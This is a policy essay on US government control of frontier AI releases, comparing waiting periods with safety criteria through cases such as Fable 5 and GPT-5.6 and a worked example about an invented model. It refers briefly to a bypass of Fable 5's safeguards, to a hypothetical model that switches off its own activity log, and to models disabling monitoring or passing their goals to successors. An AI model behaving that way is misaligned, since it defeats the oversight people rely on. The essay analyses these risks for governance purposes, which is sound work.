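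Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can repeat the comparison, and Commerce published no test results of its own.

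The government acted through a confidential letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis is doubtful. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on large numbers of these answers. The essay argues that this reply would be hard to reconcile with existing rules, which don't count potential access alone as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

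Commerce let Mythos 5 return first. According to Fortune (2026), its letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to give the model to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies, but didn't mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company says researchers from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

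Outsiders know more about this decision than about most of the voluntary pauses, but they still can't tell what led to it. The 99% figure is what Anthropic achieved, and Commerce never announced what it required. Blocking one technique also doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist the next one. The promises concern future behaviour, which nobody could have checked before 30 June. The Next Web also mentions unofficial reports that officials feared a group linked to China would exploit the flaw, and that they gave way because of industry criticism and foreign competition.

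### GPT-5.6 and about 20 companies

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer for such a limit before a model's release. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer.

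The next day, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described them more softly, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It added that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders.

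CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

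There was no condition to meet if the official is right, and if the source is right, nobody has published it. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that Sam Altman wouldn't specify the changes. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next round to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood the process. A smaller developer that wasn't in those meetings has no way to learn what OpenAI learned.

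### The framework nobody can read

The framework was supposed to replace these negotiations with a repeatable process. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. But the White House wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

The White House's AI testing framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and soon received 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says the framework was revealed only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in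 November the administration declined to hand over the key documents, despite its September agreement with the group.

Publishing a set of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them, and might help attackers too. The government could keep the test questions classified for those reasons and still publish which models it covers, how long a review lasts, who decides and what happens if they miss the deadline. The FDA published its two-month condition for Covid vaccines, which made the condition harder for the White House to weaken.

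The table compares the main rules. Only China and the export controls block a model by default.

| Rule | Trigger | Step affected | Clock | Condition | If the clock runs out | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10²⁵ calculations | Mainly release in the EU | Notice within 2 weeks; report by launch, or up to 15 business days later | Developer judges the risk acceptable | Developer may face a fine; no automatic block | Yes, since August 2026 |
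| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ calculations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Public release | Report by launch | Publish the report | Developer may face a penalty | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Public release | Report by launch | Publish the report | Developer may face a penalty | No |
| China's filing system | Public service that could influence opinion | Public launch | No fixed limit on the review | Pass marks and official acceptance | Still blocked | Yes |
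| US order of 2 June 2026 | Hacking ability, as judged by the NSA's director | Release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days of government access | None published | Developer may release | No |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Letter naming two models | Access by foreign nationals | None | Export licence | Still blocked | Yes |

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He asks, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments, which could affect testing by the UK institute.

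Conner had made the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created a licence. But OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion on 26 June, describing the regime as involuntary in practice.

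The White House can point out that its order forbids mandatory licensing, and that OpenAI was legally free to launch. A developer could test this by refusing a request and releasing its model anyway, but it would be risking its main product. Until one does, "licensing in practice" seems to fairly describe the pressure on a company, although it overstates how orderly the system is. An applicant for a drug or aircraft licence knows the standard, can see who decides, and has a formal way to challenge a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without any consistent rule.

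The government would probably need an act of Congress to make testing compulsory through the ordinary process. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rule-making. Discretion lets officials act quickly, which has some value when models change every few months, but a company can't prepare to meet a standard that officials haven't written down.

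### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei had already proposed a formal alternative in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was to regulate frontier models roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. Anthropic had previously campaigned for transparency laws such as SB 53. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thought Mythos Preview had changed that by showing that models could threaten banks and infrastructure.

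Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The evaluators could work for a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to meet security standards for their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

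Amodei's outline is mostly about release criteria. It sets no minimum waiting period, no deadline for the evaluators and no pass mark. It also leaves the burden of proof unclear. In one passage, the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that the company has to show its model is safe. In another, the government may act if it determines that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that officials have to show the model is dangerous. The difference matters when tests are saturated and neither side can prove its case, because the model would then be blocked under the first reading but allowed under the second.

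Amodei's plan would be hard to run like aviation regulation. AI lacks the agreed target for catastrophic failures that aviation has. Private evaluators could also face the kind of pressure that Boeing employees reported when they approved work on the FAA's behalf. A developer that can choose its evaluator will tend to prefer a lenient one, so the government would have to assign evaluators or check their work closely.

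The most common objection is that officials would abuse the power. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, warned a month before Amodei's essay that a gate on releases would become a tool of political power. Conner imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access before an election, or delaying a model while a competitor backed by the president's family releases its own. Amodei anticipated this problem and would limit the power to the four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but would have Congress require public disclosure and court review, and perhaps give itself the power to override the president.

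The events of June strengthen this objection, but they also weaken the case for having no law. The government removed two models from the market without the power Amodei wants to give it. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might have restrained the government more than the existing rules did.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the U.S. government's limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Its argument concerned the administration's actions, but a mandatory test would raise the same concern. A rule for all American developers would stop them from undercutting one another on safety, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. The effect on competition depends on how long testing takes. Two or three weeks is short compared with an American lead of several months, but a review as long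 as China's own filing process could use up most of that lead.

The power to block that Amodei proposes also applies to release, so a company could keep using a model internally after it failed the tests. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which isn't a reply to Amodei, proposes nearly the opposite order for models that are close to automating AI research: companies should release them publicly before using them for that research. A regulator could avoid choosing between the two orders by requiring the same tests before internal use, at least for research, but it would then need to know what a company was running on its own computers.

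## When is a fixed wait better than a criterion, and how can the two be combined?

Amodei's June plan covered only releases, but in November he extended it to models that a company keeps for itself. His new outline of a law includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. It would let the government block training and internal deployment as well as release. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

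If officials could already block a dangerous model, the value of adding a fixed wait would depend mostly on how good the tests are and how well the people judging them can resist pressure.

### What a date does that a judgement can't

The legal economist Louis Kaplow studied a similar choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone drives. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a judge decides afterwards what was reasonable. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to find the right number, but less to apply. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare and varied ones.

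Frontier models don't fit neatly into either group. Each differs from the last in ways that matter, which favours a standard. But developers now release them often, and a careful assessment can take experts weeks, so applying a standard to each model takes a lot of expert time. Whoever approves a model also has to decide before its release, while the company loses money every day, whereas a traffic judge decides after the event and often knows whether anyone got hurt.

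A fixed wait is useful because it is hard to argue away. An executive who wants to launch on day 40 of a 60-day wait has to break the rule openly, while a vague criterion would let them interpret the results favorably. A wait also allows time for faults to emerge that nobody thought to test for, and for people outside the company to prepare.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details if the maker misses the deadline. This puts pressure on the maker without requiring the team to judge whether the maker is trying hard enough. If the fix arrives in time, Project Zero normally adds a true waiting period of 30 days before publishing, which protects users while they install the fix.

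A waiting period delays good products as much as bad ones. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a system that makes Jurković's colleagues wait seven days for new packages from two public code registries, to protect against hijacked packages. The system blocked 71 downloads in its first 12 days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. This wait works because other people use and inspect the packages in the meantime. The public can't do that with an unreleased AI model, so an internal wait is only as useful as the testing that the company and its assessors do during it.

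The earlier example of a hidden flaw shows when each kind of rule does better. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have such a flaw, and testers find it at a rate of 0.3 a week. Under a criterion with no minimum time, the developer tests for two weeks and fixes every flaw it finds. Under an eight-week wait with no criterion, the developer chooses to fix 70% of the flaws it finds.

| Rule | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Flawed models released, out of 100 |
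|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion only, two weeks of testing | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Eight-week wait only, testing throughout | 9.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Eight-week wait only, testing stops after two weeks | 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Both, testing throughout | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

The wait does better than the criterion if testers keep working and the developer fixes more than about half of what they find. The criterion does better if testers are idle or the developer is reluctant to fix what they find. If the tests can't detect the flaw, the developer releases all ten flawed models under every rule.

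### Are the tests good enough to rely on?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks safety cases aren't yet a workable criterion, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

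Westover argues that even a "magic box" that always detected dangerous deployments would not be enough, because a spy could still steal the methods behind a model that its developer had decided not to use. Rivals may also doubt a company's promise to stop later, when things look dangerous, but they can see that it is slowing down now. As a stopgap, Westover suggests barring companies from using any model made in the past six months for AI research, or limiting the computing power they use for that research.

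The best reply comes from the same group of forecasters, AI Futures Project, whose *How to pace the US frontier* treats a well-run system of risk limits as the ideal because a fixed restriction can't be adjusted to what testers find. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, it should stop using that model until it has a remedy, however long that takes. Risk limits also reward a company for choosing a safer but more expensive design, while a fixed wait imposes the same delay either way.

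The group's example of such a limit is an existential risk (the risk of extinction or of humanity permanently losing control) below 1% a month for each company. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormously high and compares it with the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft. An assessor would also have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk without any past catastrophes to learn from.

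Showing that a model is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is safe. Westover argues persuasively that today's tests can prove little, but testers who have watched a model disable its monitoring don't need a mature science of risk to justify blocking it. So criteria can already stop models with known faults, and a minimum wait is most useful for faults that nobody has found yet.

### Waiting before a model builds its successor

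Amodei's wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He considers this a spectrum. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, for example. At the far end, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them.

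His proposal would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer than 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei said the number of days may increase over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

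This is a waiting period in the strict sense, because the quoted promise doesn't require anyone to test the model during those 14 days. It also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and what the purpose of a piece of research is. Much work on AI agents makes them both safer and more capable.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter scheme that defines more precisely when the wait begins. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the hash is sent. The wait would initially be ten days and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, take longer to show up.

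A hash lets an auditor confirm which version the developer filed, and when, without holding a copy of the weights. If the developer changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches. The developer therefore can't start the waiting period with a rough early version and then deploy a different one. That loophole weakened the wait in Qi's game when firms could keep working on the model.

annawang would let the developer go on training a checkpoint while it waits. Blocking training would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Their methods would also keep improving in the meantime, and could produce a sudden jump once training resumed. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. There is also a minimum level of ability, so that the rule doesn't catch harmless models.

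The scheme includes a penalty for developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered, but doesn't set its size. It also still needs a way to measure "substantially more capable", so even this rule about dates depends on a criterion to decide which models have to wait.

If a developer files a checkpoint every week, it gets a newly usable model every week once the initial wait is over. With a ten-day wait, the newest model its staff can use is between 10 and 17 days old. The developer always has a model to work with, but that model lags slightly behind its best one.

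The AI Futures Project tentatively proposes a much longer lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. It would also have the most effect when AI is speeding up research quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object.

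| Proposal | Length | Clock starts | What the company can't do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Use the model to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | After training | Use it for research aimed at improving capabilities |
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | When an auditor receives the hash | Use it internally for anything except safety testing |
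| Westover | 6 months | When the company makes the model | Use it for AI research |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | When training finishes | Use it to do or assist AI research |

### How much would these waits slow AI down?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested two of these waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best AI model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one.

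Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published the group's own estimates a day earlier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
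|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He assumes that the 14-day wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. He stresses that the uncertainty is high. The two sets of figures are similar, but they come from the same model, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

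A 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days, because slower research also delays the models that would have sped up later research. Suppose that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to the ability of the best model it can use, and that this ability doubles every 180 days without a wait. With a 60-day wait, the model doing the research is always about 17% weaker than the newest one, so each doubling takes 218 days and the total delay after three doublings is 114 days. With a 14-day wait, the total delay is 28 days. The AI Futures Project's model is more elaborate, but a wait compounds in the same way.

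Häggström made a rougher estimate by imagining six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost control and assuming that all progress would stop for 14 days each time. He considered the resulting 84-day delay far too short. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half of his, mainly because research continues during a wait.

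All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies could delay the rapid phase by a year if they limited capabilities research to 15% of their computing from January 2027. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps about as good as lags, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect later.

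The size of the effect also depends on how much of the research AI does. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50% after allowing for the extra computing that Anthropic gave its researchers. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this formula, a wait that removed a fifth of the effective labour would slow progress by about 12%, and halving the computing would slow it by about 27%.

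Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would have even less effect. Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The company's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever that research discovers.

Besides slowing AI down, a wait can give developers and outside testers time to find problems. According to The Straits Times, Amodei claims the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Anthropic gave outside testers the model on the first day of a 14-day wait, they would have nearly five times as long as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. A short wait before internal use could be more valuable for testing than for slowing AI down, but Anthropic would have to promise the testing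 as well as the wait.

### Checking what a company runs on its own computers

A wait before internal use is much harder to check than one before public release, which removes part of the usual argument for dates. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an auditor would need to know whether the company is running the restricted model on computers the auditor can't see, having an outside customer use the model for research and bring back the results, or doing its research with another company's newer model.

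A filed hash would not reveal any of this, since it identifies a model without showing where the model is running. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use all their computing, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would also have to check for hidden computers. He thinks nearly every way of slowing AI needs this kind of accounting, including rules that require particular safeguards. A regulator can't enforce "no training until the safeguards are ready" without knowing whether a company is training.

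An internal wait is still somewhat easier to audit than a safety case. Auditors with good records can establish whether a model was running on 10 March, but they can disagree about whether it was safe.

### Should the public get a model first?

Public release is the easiest step to check, but a wait there may guard against the wrong danger. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland warned that a model used for research could pass unintended goals to its successor long before any release test. The successor might also outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, and its usefulness would put them under strong pressure to do so.

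The obvious objection is that criminals and terrorists can also use a public model, and the harm they do might outweigh any benefit from closing the gap between internal and public models. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland accepts that delaying the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes the next few weeks or months safer. Lifland finds the effect over one to five years less clear, because gradual release shows people what the risks are and lets more defenders work on them. A long delay followed by a big jump in public capabilities could leave society less prepared than a series of small steps.

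He also thinks biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking. But a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help, whereas refusing hacking requests hinders the people who repair software. He concedes that releasing a model may speed up rival companies' research, which he thinks is plausibly the biggest drawback.

His answer on misuse is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws. It is weaker for biology, because wider access to a model won't quickly produce a vaccine, and one successful biological attack could do more harm than several years of gradual release would prevent. Until a developer's biological safeguards have withstood serious attempts to break them, delaying public release is justified even if the delay does nothing about misalignment.

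METR points out that theft and internal misuse can do harm before a model is released. It recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and avoid building one that their protections can't handle. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, because it can prevent outsiders from misusing the model. A rule therefore needs separate conditions for internal use and public release, based on the danger at each step.

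Under the nine-month lag, companies would probably release a model to the public before using it for research, since few would keep a finished model off the market that long. Outsiders could then discover the model's faults before it helped build the next one.

### A combined rule for one invented model

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides ways of slowing AI into limits on resources, safety standards that a developer must meet, and speed limits, and recommends combining all three in sequence. Combining a fixed wait with criteria for even a single model involves several choices. Suppose a developer finishes a model called Larch on 1 March, and it is much better at AI research than anything the company has used before.

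Staff can't use Larch for ordinary work until testers have had it for at least 30 days. Public release can come no sooner than 30 days after internal use begins, and research on Larch's successors no sooner than 60 days after. The 30 days are a guess, as any number would be until developers have a record of when serious faults appear.

Before internal use, outside experts must complete 800 hours of testing, and the developer must fix every severe fault they find. Before public release, the final safeguards against biological misuse must also withstand 100 hours of expert attempts to break them. The required hours prevent the developer from letting the 30 days pass without any testing.

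The clock for the minimum time runs only while the testers have access. The developer files Larch's hash on 1 March, but the testers' accounts don't work until 5 March, so the clock starts then. It stops for three days when they lose access, so the minimum time ends on 7 April instead of 31 March. Without this rule, a developer could use up the wait by being slow to help its testers.

On 25 March the testers discover that Larch turns off its own activity log whenever logging slows it down. The developer retrains it and files a new hash on 12 April. For a repair aimed at one fault, the rule requires 14 more days. All the automated tests must be run again, and at least 200 of the 800 expert-hours must be spent on the new version. An auditor decides whether the repair is that narrow. Restarting the full wait would move the earliest date to 12 May and discourage the company from repairing smaller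 faults, but with no restart it could deploy a version that hardly anyone had tested.

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a similar cycle at the company. If researchers see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in fine-tuning and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans. Larch's developer should have to change plans too, because a company that retrains and retests often enough may eventually get a clean result by luck. After a third failed repair, the full 30 days start again, and the developer has to explain what it will do differently.

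Internal use can begin on the latest of three dates: the end of the minimum time (7 April), 14 days after the last repair (26 April), and the day a reviewer accepts that Larch has met the conditions. The experts finish their hours on 27 April and the reviewer signs on 29 April, so internal use can begin that day. Under a plain 30-day wait, staff could have started using the faulty version on 31 March. If the only condition had been "no unresolved severe fault", they could have started on 1 March, before anyone had looked for faults.

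The developer's head of safety signs a statement that the company has disclosed every severe fault it knows about. The lead outside tester signs a list of what the team finished and what it didn't have time for. A government reviewer, who doesn't report to anyone with a launch date to meet, then makes the decision.

The reviewer also needs an option between yes and no. Larch might recognise so many tests that its good behaviour in them means little, and another month of the same tests wouldn't help. The reviewer could then let a small group of staff use Larch with full logging and no access to training code, and decide again after 30 days. Limited use of this kind has already revealed faults that OpenAI's tests missed.

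The reviewer has ten business days to decide once the evidence is complete. If the deadline passes, Larch stays blocked, unlike a new drug under the American law of 1938. The case then goes automatically to a more senior official, who has to decide within five days or publish the reasons for the delay. For a model clearly weaker than ones already in use, the default could be approval, which would leave reviewers more time for models like Larch.

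If nothing else goes wrong, the public gets Larch on 29 May and researchers can use it to build its successor from 28 June. Those dates are 89 and 119 days after the developer finished the first version. Leads among the top companies last only a few months, so a developer could lose its lead if it were the only one following this rule. Few companies would accept the rule unless their main rivals had to follow it too.

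In an emergency, annawang's scheme would let an auditor release one named checkpoint early, for that incident only, and another body would later confirm or revoke the decision. Suppose that on 20 April an older model is attacking outside computers and Larch could help stop it. Larch's permission could expire after seven days, and the auditor would keep a record of everything Larch did. A competitor's launch would not count as an emergency.
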